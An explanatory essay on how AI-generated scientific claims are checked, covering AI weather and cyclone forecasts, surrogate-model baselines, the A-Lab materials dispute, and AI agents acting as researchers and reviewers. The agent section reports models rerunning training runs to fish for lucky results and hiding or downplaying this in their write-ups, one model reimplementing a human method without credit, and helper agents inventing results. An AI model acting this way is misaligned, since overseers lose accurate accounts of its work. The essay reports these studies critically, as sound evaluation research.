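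Across all of 2020, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES did better at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and they underestimated heat and wind records more when the old record was broken by a larger margin. This error grew almost linearly with the margin, as if the predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

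Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, which fits the failure of the networks that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong cyclones. In a press release from Zhang's university, KIT (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why an average looks timid

Six months later, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, gave a different explanation. The AI models in the earlier study were deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. Developers typically train such models to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather.

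Suppose the record temperature is 40°C, and on a certain kind of day there is an 80 percent chance of 36°C and a 20 percent chance of 42°C. A model that has learned these odds perfectly and minimises squared error will always forecast the average, 37.2°C, so it will never forecast a record. A simulation run once for each such day, with the same odds, forecasts 42°C on a fifth of them, which is how often records occur. Yet the average forecast has a mean squared error of 5.8, half the simulation's 11.5.

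On the days that reached 42°C, the predicted average is 4.8 degrees too low, even though the model had nothing left to learn. If some days could reach 44°C, the shortfall on those days would be larger. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond the record* about the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues observed. Selecting more extreme outcomes increases the apparent underestimate even when the forecast of the average is perfect.

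However, this explanation is incomplete. On days that reach 42°C, a run with the same odds still predicts 36°C four times out of five, because it has no information about which days will be hot. Its mean squared error on those days is 28.8, compared with 23.0 for the average. A run with no extra information should therefore do worse than the average even on record-breaking events, but HRES did better. Either HRES had better information about these events, or it predicted extreme values too often, or the AI models' forecasts were worse than the ideal average.

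A test like this, which scores only the extremes that happened, favors models that predict extremes too often. A model that forecast 42°C every day would have no error on the days that set a record of 42°C. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues discussed it and added tests that count false alarms, in which HRES still did better than the AI models.

### Comparing ensembles

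Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles to avoid comparing an average with a single run. The European centre runs its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs that exceed a record is the forecast probability of breaking it. Newer AI models also produce many possible forecasts. The study used two from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. WeatherGen is an operational version of the GenCast model.

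The Brier score measures the quality of such probabilities as the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the example above, an ensemble that always gives a 20 percent chance of a record scores 0.16, and one that always gives zero scores 0.20. The better ensemble's score is 20 percent lower, so it has a Brier skill of 20 percent relative to the other.

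In forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 24 percent relative to the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen had 21 percent. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, while 9 to 17 percent were hotter than every member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts issued 36 hours ahead and all 50 issued 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to values near the observed temperature.

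The 39 to 45 percent figure makes the physics-based model look worse than it is. Its ensemble is known to be too narrow near the ground, and many weather services correct this statistically before they issue a forecast. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, only 9 to 16 percent of records exceeded every member, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier skill was only 14 percent. The AI models also had a smaller advantage at 5,778 weather stations, where 50 to 52 percent of records exceeded every member, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

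The study covers one year and one variable, temperature, which varies smoothly and is therefore easier to predict than rain or a cyclone's winds. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on cold and wind as well as heat, also for 2022, with forecasts up to ten days ahead. Their score reflected both the probability of a record and its size. Two days ahead, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble, by 18 to 34 percent for heat and 34 to 41 percent for cold. For wind, three scored 16 to 19 percent better, but a small version of GenCast scored 29 percent worse.

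The AI models' advantage for heat grew to between 55 and 62 percent for temperatures far beyond the old record, the opposite of what one would expect from a soft cap. But only 28 cases were that extreme, some probably from the same heatwaves, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such temperatures about eight times as often as they occurred. Much of the AI models' advantage therefore came from fewer false alarms. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from occasions when no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it does not show that a model is better at predicting the record-breaking heatwaves that do occur. For extreme cold, by contrast, all four AI models improved on the physics-based ensemble when the events did happen.

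### How the score changes the ranking

Zhang also co-authored a reply to the original study. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same deterministic forecasts for 2022, from HRES and three AI models, in several ways.

HRES generally had the lowest squared error when only observed records were scored, as in the original study. On a weighted squared error that covers all days but counts only errors involving values beyond the record, HRES did much worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. No model was consistently best on a third score, calculated after recalibrating every model's forecasts in the same way.

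The figures for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, explain the reversal.

| Model | Share of records missed | False alarms as a share of forecast records | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more records but also raised more false alarms. Neither score is neutral, because the one restricted to observed records leaves out false alarms, while the weighted one penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A health service that fears missing a heatwave might prefer HRES, and a grid operator that pays for every false alarm might prefer Aurora. Exaggeration can't fully explain HRES's smaller errors, since HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records and still had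 the smallest errors on them.

Biegert and colleagues found that the four models were about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in calibration. An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), also recalibrated the forecasts and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. Both studies fitted the recalibration to the same data they used for scoring, so it should improve future forecasts by less.

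How well AI models score also depends on the reference data. Neither ERA5 nor the European centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of current conditions, is a direct measurement, and they often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Their main results used the operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned both AI models. When forecasts were scored against ERA5 instead, most of the AI advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight UTC, which is night over most land. For 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst when scored against the operational analysis.

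Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar reversal when they repeated the original comparison with deterministic models. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in 2020, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when every model was scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when every model was scored against the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of scoring most AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. They also tested operational AI models against that analysis, but HRES performs better relative to AI models with that reference. For wind records, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence against deterministic AI models is therefore stronger for wind records than for temperature records.

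### Tropical cyclones: track and intensity

A cyclone forecast can predict a storm's track correctly but get its strength wrong. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, evaluated track and strength separately for 178 hurricane-strength cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Each 15-day forecast began about 12 hours before the first wind report for the storm. To score the track, the team turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked the probability it assigned to the storm's actual position.

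In 2025, FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, had better track scores than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms the team could score. If the two were equally good and the storms independent, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 20 million seasons. FGN also beat GenCast on 61 percent of the storms, but chance alone would produce a margin that large about one time in ten.

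The study tested 41 storms and excluded 12 others because too few ensemble members contained a recognisable match. Every storm tested did form, so the study can't show how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms.

The AI models did less well on intensity. Both put the strongest winds in the right places more often than the physics-based ensemble, but those winds were too weak, especially earlier in the forecast. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds were on average within 10 percent of the operational analysis. In the AI storms, lower pressure still went with stronger wind almost as closely as in the analysis (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, against −0.88).

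The weak winds may come from the training data. Peak winds in the ERA5 reanalysis are weaker than in the operational analysis, and the AI models' storms stayed close to ERA5 in intensity even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis. If so, the models learned the reanalysis well, including its errors, and a better network trained on the same data would also produce winds that are too weak.

### AI models at the National Hurricane Center

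The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time forecasts during the 2025 hurricane season. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that staff and partners tested the models thoroughly before forecasters used them for any operational decision. Forecasters then consulted them alongside the physics-based models they already used. Cangialosi and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts.

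| Region | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | Similar at most lead times; official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours |
| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours | DeepMind the best single model to 48 hours; regional hurricane models better after that |

The comparison excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because the model was not yet available. The official forecasts were also not independent of the model. Forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions, so some of the official forecasts' accuracy may be due to the model.

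DeepMind's lead over some physics-based models was much larger. In a preliminary calculation by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, reported by TechSpot, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US global model.

Other AI models had a more uneven record. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European centre's AI model predicted tracks better than the centre's physics-based model but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the physics-based model also had little or no intensity skill, so poor intensity forecasts are not unique to AI. The success of DeepMind's model is not evidence that another AI model can be trusted.

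DeepMind's model did notably well on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025. In its slides, NOAA, the center's parent agency, rated DeepMind's track forecasts for the storm as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones and far better than those of any other single model. Hogsett agreed that the AI models identified the likely track and intensity very early, but noted that traditional models did better on other storms and declined to judge a new tool by one case.

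Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, as of 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had again forecast storm tracks more accurately than all other publicly available models and the official forecast, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. A second good season makes luck a less likely explanation. But a strong El Niño kept the Atlantic quiet, and Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, gives final counts of one hurricane in the Atlantic and ten in the eastern Pacific. The season therefore adds little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes.

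### How quickly a verdict ages

Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, but the models they tested date from around 2023. They expected newer probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records, since those models learn from the same history. By October, two studies had found that newer probabilistic models did not have similar trouble with heat records. The physics-based forecasts used for comparison have also changed, since the European centre has increased its ensemble's resolution since 2022, the year both studies used.

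Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, compared Pangu-Weather's forecasts of 104 storms with those of the European centre's model. Pangu-Weather's track errors were on average 13.5 percent smaller for ordinary storms, but 9.4 percent larger for 14 storms that turned suddenly. The researchers attributed this partly to the rarity of sudden turns in the training data, yet Pangu-Weather's errors were 33 percent smaller for seven storms that looped, which are even rarer. The Hurricane Center's later results do not report sudden-turning storms separately, so it is unclear whether newer models have the same weakness.

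An evaluation of a weather model is useful only if readers know the model version, the period, the reference data and the metric. Forecasters can update the evaluation fairly easily by testing a new version on past weather that it did not train on, then comparing its live forecasts with the old version's for a season. In September 2026 Google was already running its next ensemble, WeatherNext 3, experimentally.

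### What frequent feedback can and cannot do

Weather forecasts are checked frequently, which makes it easier to establish trust in a machine learning model. Weather services already pay for satellites, aircraft and stations and already run physics-based models, so testing one more model adds little expense. Forecasters also don't need a theory of why a neural network works to see that its predicted storm tracks have been more accurate than its rivals' for two seasons.

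A record of good forecasts supports using a model only for the purposes that people have checked. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI models that forecast well lacked the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can predict the real atmosphere. With 24-hour steps, Pangu-Weather gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but did not reproduce the effect. With one-hour steps, its disturbances grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. A scientist who used the more accurate version to study the limits of predictability would get a misleading answer, even if that version had forecast well for years.

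Even weather forecasters get little feedback on the rarest events, with only 28 extreme heat cases and a single Atlantic hurricane in 2026. Most other sciences get far less feedback than weather forecasting on any kind of claim, whether about Livermore's next fusion design or Humboldt Glacier's mass in 2100. Researchers in these fields can also record predictions in advance and score competing models on the same cases, but they lack the forecasters' supply of new cases.

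## How AI-generated research claims fare when others check them

Outside fields like weather forecasting, people rarely find out whether a research claim is right unless somebody repeats the work. Researchers have done this for published claims about surrogates, for materials from a robotic laboratory, and for papers and calculations by AI agents (language models that can run code and use other software over many steps).

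### Weak baselines and leakage

A paper about a surrogate usually claims that the model is accurate and faster than a conventional solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked the speed claims for fluid mechanics equations. They looked for every such comparison available by April 2023 and found 82 papers, 76 of which claimed to beat the conventional solver.

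One review judged 76 papers on whether they compared the surrogate and the solver at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the solver was an efficient one for the problem. Sixty of them (79 percent) failed at least one of these tests.

The rule about accuracy matters because any solver can be made faster by accepting larger errors. When a second-order solver simulates a two-dimensional flow, doubling the mesh spacing and the time step makes it about 8 times as fast and its error 4 times as large. Doing this twice makes it 64 times as fast, with 16 times the error. A neural network that is 60 times as fast as the original solver, with 16 times its error, is therefore no better than the same solver on a coarser mesh.

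McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison for ten papers using stronger solvers, which beat the machine learning method in seven cases. In the most-cited paper, a speed-up of up to 1,000 times fell to 7 times, which is still useful. In the next most-cited, a network reported as 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose well-known papers on simple problems, so these ten cases don't show how often such claims fail across the field.

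Unfavourable results were also hard to find. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed networks, which are generally slower than conventional solvers on these problems. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts compared the speeds of the two methods, whereas 61 of the 76 abstracts from papers that claimed an advantage did so.

The review excluded weather, climate and ice flow, so it does not cover most of the surrogates discussed in earlier sections. It is also a few years old, and some researchers now publish negative results, as Thümmler and Kuroda did in their work on a collapsing star.

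Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model during training, which inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies 60 percent of medical scans from new patients, but 30 percent of the test scans come from patients who also appear in the training data, and it gets all of those right. Its test score will be 72 percent. Splitting hourly weather data at random into training and test sets causes the same problem, because the weather at three o'clock closely resembles the weather at two.

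Kapoor and Narayanan, cited by McGreivy and Hakim, combined 22 earlier surveys of reproducibility problems, including leakage. The surveys covered 294 papers in 17 fields. An outsider can often find leakage by reading the code and correct it by splitting the data differently, without new measurements.

### The A-Lab's new materials

Claims about physical objects are harder to check. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. The targets came from databases of quantum-mechanical calculations. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine learning models identified the products by X-ray diffraction.

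A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. The software compared each measured scattering pattern with the one calculated for the predicted structure. If the two patterns matched well enough and the target made up most of the sample, the synthesis counted as a success.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues examined the claimed materials and concluded that none was new. They found the automated fits to the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also objected that the calculations had given each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

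Ceder replied that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that a human expert could fit the patterns better, but defended the syntheses.

The identifications lacked independent validation. The software looked for the predicted structure, so it could report a match without testing whether a known disordered compound would explain the pattern as well. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound often have very similar patterns, and the ordered one may differ only by a few weak extra peaks. A crystallographer could have compared both explanations for a random sample of the products. If two thirds of the products had this problem and the crystallographer could recognise it, a sample of five would have missed it less than 1 percent of the time. Such checks will matter more if the Genesis Mission connects AI systems to laboratories as planned.

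### AI agents as researchers

The A-Lab's software carried out a plan that people had designed. In newer tests, an AI agent receives a research question and designs the plan itself.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique that would beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch measured each model's improvement as a share of that achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

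Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain when scores were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous calculation gives Sol 35 percent, but its technique made training much slower. Sol's gain also seems to have come from existing methods that it copied.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Picking the best of several runs, like an optimiser picking the highest of many predictions, can make a useless technique look like an improvement. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely.

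The write-ups contained few false statements. They described the techniques in detail but left out that the techniques had little effect or that others had invented them. Epoch's staff found these omissions by reading the transcripts and checking each result, which someone with only the write-up could not have done.

Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Both still scored below SDPO. Astra did best, by partially reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it. These results cover only one invention, which may have been unusually hard to match.

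In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on complete research projects. They took the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

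The agents did all of the engineering, though most of the collaborators the team polled beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the software that ran the agents, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

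The agents tended to draw broad conclusions from weak tests. One had to design a detector for data that differ from what a model was trained on, similar to those that warn when a surrogate is extrapolating. It tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, finishing with 59 percent of its model budget unspent. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

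The exact scores warrant caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the AI reviewer that the team built into the system never recommended acceptance either, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults.

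Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Sol, which took part in both studies, reported a negative result honestly in the repeated project but concealed its reruns in Epoch's test. The instructions may explain the difference, since Epoch asked for a better score, whereas a research paper can report a failure. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

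Agents have done better when they could measure their own progress. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that agents significantly reduced ten kinds of AI model misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery.

Checking individual statements gives more detail than judging a whole paper. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses data and writes scientific reports. Independent scientists judged 79.4 percent of the statements they checked to be accurate. If a conclusion depended on five such statements and their errors were independent, all five would be accurate only about 32 percent of the time.

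### Calculations in theoretical physics

AI systems can be more reliable than the people checking them when the question is precise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Many are variations on published work, such as repeating a black hole calculation in four dimensions instead of five. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess.

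With internet access and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the internet, it got 46. The one problem it failed with internet access required an equation that would reproduce a plotted curve, and no other model solved it either.

When the physicists re-examined several other problems that Astra seemed to have gotten wrong, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. They would have been less likely to notice a mistake that Astra and an expert both made, because the two answers would have matched. The answers are so hard to guess that two wrong ones should rarely match unless both relied on the same faulty formula.

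Progress has been fast. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues described the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* as "mostly unsolved" by the best models of the time.

Errors in answer keys are common enough to have distorted other tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six sets of physics questions. In three sets drawn from public sources, they examined 152 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. The model had actually erred in only four. In the others, the question or its official answer was defective, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer, in one case because the answer was written as *P*/(3√6) instead of √6*P*/18.

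On a harder set called CritPt, Sol's score rose from 32 percent to 88 percent after the audit. Most of the increase came from the new grading procedure, since Sol scored 83 percent under it before the physicists repaired any questions. These scores cover somewhat different groups of questions.

For four of the six sets, the auditors looked only at questions that Sol had apparently failed every time. So they could remove defective questions that had counted against Sol, but not ones where a wrong answer had been marked correct. The corrected scores for those sets are probably somewhat too high, although this can't explain all of the improvement.

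Astra's one failure in 50 problems is only a rough guide to how often it would fail on other research calculations. The problems were not a random sample, because the organisers invited physicists they knew, and each problem needed a checkable answer that nobody planned to publish soon. Even in a random sample of 50, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Each agent also attempted the full set only once.

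The test also did not check any answer against experiments or observations. Each problem specified a theory or model, and the task was to work out what followed from it, so a correct answer is closer to verification than to validation. Chandra and colleagues stress that physicists also have to construct theories and choose worthwhile questions. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related but easier problem when the original is too hard, though the researchers have not measured this.

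### Correct answers with faulty arguments

Grading only the final answer can miss a faulty derivation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions, written by three models released before GPT-6 Astra. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16 percent) contained a false step. In some cases the model may have remembered the answer, guessed it or made errors that cancelled out.

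If the same share applied to Astra's 49 correct answers, about eight would have a flawed derivation, but a stronger model may well do better. Reviewers also find it hard to agree on such errors. A team of physicists and a pair of AI models agreed only 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained such an error.

A faulty derivation matters little to someone who needs only the number and has confirmed it independently, but much more to someone who reuses the argument for a new problem. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of theoretical physics tasks, includes 43 problems that change the conditions of a published result, partly because matching a number does not show that the argument behind it is valid. Mathematicians can use software to check every step of a formal proof, but few physics arguments are written in that form.

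### AI as a reviewer

AI systems could help check the growing number of AI-generated claims, but their judgements can depend too heavily on the answer they expect. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the same solutions. Telling the models the correct final answer raised their average accuracy from 64 to 80 percent, with sound and faulty solutions weighted equally. They caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions that had wrong answers, but there was no evidence that they caught more of those that had correct answers.

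The team then gave seven of the models false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the models flagged an error 66 percentage points less often than with the true key. When the key contradicted a correct solution, they flagged an error 58 points more often, and usually blamed a sound step in the middle of the argument. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that AI graders also deferred to flawed model solutions, even when a student-style answer had clear and consistent working.

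This makes AI reviewers a weak safeguard against errors in the reference answer. If such a reviewer had been given the physicists' faulty solutions in *TheoPhysEval*, it might have reported nonexistent mistakes in Astra's correct work. It is safer to have the reviewer solve the problem before seeing anyone else's answer.

Research proposals have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

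The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of ability, because the best of ten models guessing at random would score about 58 percent on average. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The models may therefore be poor judges of research ideas even when they are excellent at calculations.

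However, *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which one in each pair turned out better. The experts could share a mistaken preference, in which case a model that disagreed with them would be right.

An AI reviewer's prompt can also make it appear strict or lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught 5 percent of unsound proposals with an ordinary prompt and approved all of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56 percent of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Evaluating an AI reviewer therefore requires measuring both kinds of error.

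Agents can also respond badly to the flaws that reviewers find. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments. When one outside AI reviewer was much more favourable than the others, both agents gave its review too much weight.

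### Comparing the checks

These studies used the word "failure" for very different outcomes.

| Check | Source of the right answer | How people chose the cases | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGreivy and Hakim | Two rules for fair comparison, plus ten reruns | Every relevant paper they could find | An unfair comparison of speed |
| Leeman and colleagues | X-ray patterns and known compounds | All of the A-Lab's claimed materials | No convincing evidence of a new material |
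| Owen and Bye | A human paper the models had not seen | One invention | A smaller gain than the human method's |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Researchers who had studied the same question | Two unpublished papers | Rejection by those researchers |
| Chandra and colleagues | Experts' solutions, corrected where necessary | 50 problems from invited physicists | A wrong final answer |
| Baig and colleagues | Experts' preferences | 92 pairs on which experts were confident | Disagreement with the experts |

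The success in physics is compatible with the rejected papers, because a paper can fail for being unoriginal, unclear or based on a poor choice of experiment even if every number in it is right. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues supplied code to reproduce all of their results. In the physics test, people had already chosen the question and made sure it had an answer. The agent also did not have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough.

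The failures may also become outdated sooner than the successes, because stronger models have appeared since Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. But newer models still fall short on some tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

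None of these studies estimates the error rate of the AI-generated claims that scientists rely on. That would require a random sample of those claims, including unpublished ones, because anyone can easily generate many papers and report only those that reviewers accept. It would also require people who can check each claim without relying on the AI system's account of its work.

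## Applying these methods to claims people cannot recompute

Reviewers may be unable to recompute a scientific claim because a single reference run takes months, because there are too many claims, or because the argument is too long. For example, in September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It ran to about 13 million lines, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics. A person would need about 450 days to read it at one line a second for eight hours a day.

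Philosophers call this problem epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a computation as opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if no human being could know them all.

An ordinary simulation is opaque mostly because it runs too fast for anyone to follow. A review of Humphreys's earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, mentions another cause, the lack of an explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs. Neural networks come close to lacking one, since a person can list every weight and still find no rule that explains a particular prediction. San Pedro recounts that Humphreys saw these issues as part of an "anthropocentric predicament", the question of how people can evaluate computational methods.

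The difficult claims to check are those that are both opaque and too expensive to recompute. A claim can have one of these properties without the other. A forecaster can rerun a learned weather model in minutes without being able to follow its steps, while anyone can understand the procedure of a clinical trial but few can afford to repeat it.

### What carries over from surrogates

ASME, the FDA and the National Academies wrote their rules for models. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues also cover using a model to support a scientific claim, but none of these sources covers an AI agent that designs a study, runs it and reports the result. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from their rules, and nobody has tested it as a complete procedure.

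| Practice | Published basis | Possible counterpart for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use and domain | Jakeman, Barba and colleagues: specify the purpose, the quantities of interest and the four domains | The claim names a measurable quantity and the conditions under which it should hold |
| Criteria fixed in advance | National Academies: declare them for a task and an operating regime | Reviewers also limit how many attempts the agent may make |
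| Rigour scaled to consequence | VVUQ 40, the FDA and Sandia | Reviewers start with the claims that people will act on or build on |
| Checks cheaper than recomputation | Ernst and colleagues: error bounds from residuals | Reviewers test conserved quantities, special cases or a formal proof |
| Random audit | Statisticians' rule of three | Reviewers draw from all finished claims, including unpublished ones |
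| Independent tests | FDA: test data from another trial, health care system or batch | The test uses different data, methods and people from the original work |
| Demotion | National Academies: advisory or exploratory use, or shadow mode | People treat the claim as a hypothesis |

Claims need careful wording because, unlike models, they have no fixed list of outputs. Hardly any measurement could refute an agent's report that an alloy "resists corrosion", but a laboratory can test the claim that the alloy loses less than 0.1 millimetres of thickness a year in seawater between 5 and 30°C.

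The limit on attempts matters because agents can make so many. If a useless technique has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, 20 attempts give a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The models in Epoch AI's experiment reran nearly identical training runs and could have benefited from luck. Reviewers who can't limit the attempts can test the winner again on new data.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose an agent reports that multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives *C*. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check in 1977:

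1. Pick a random vector *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Calculate *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, which takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications.
3. Reject *C* if the two results differ.

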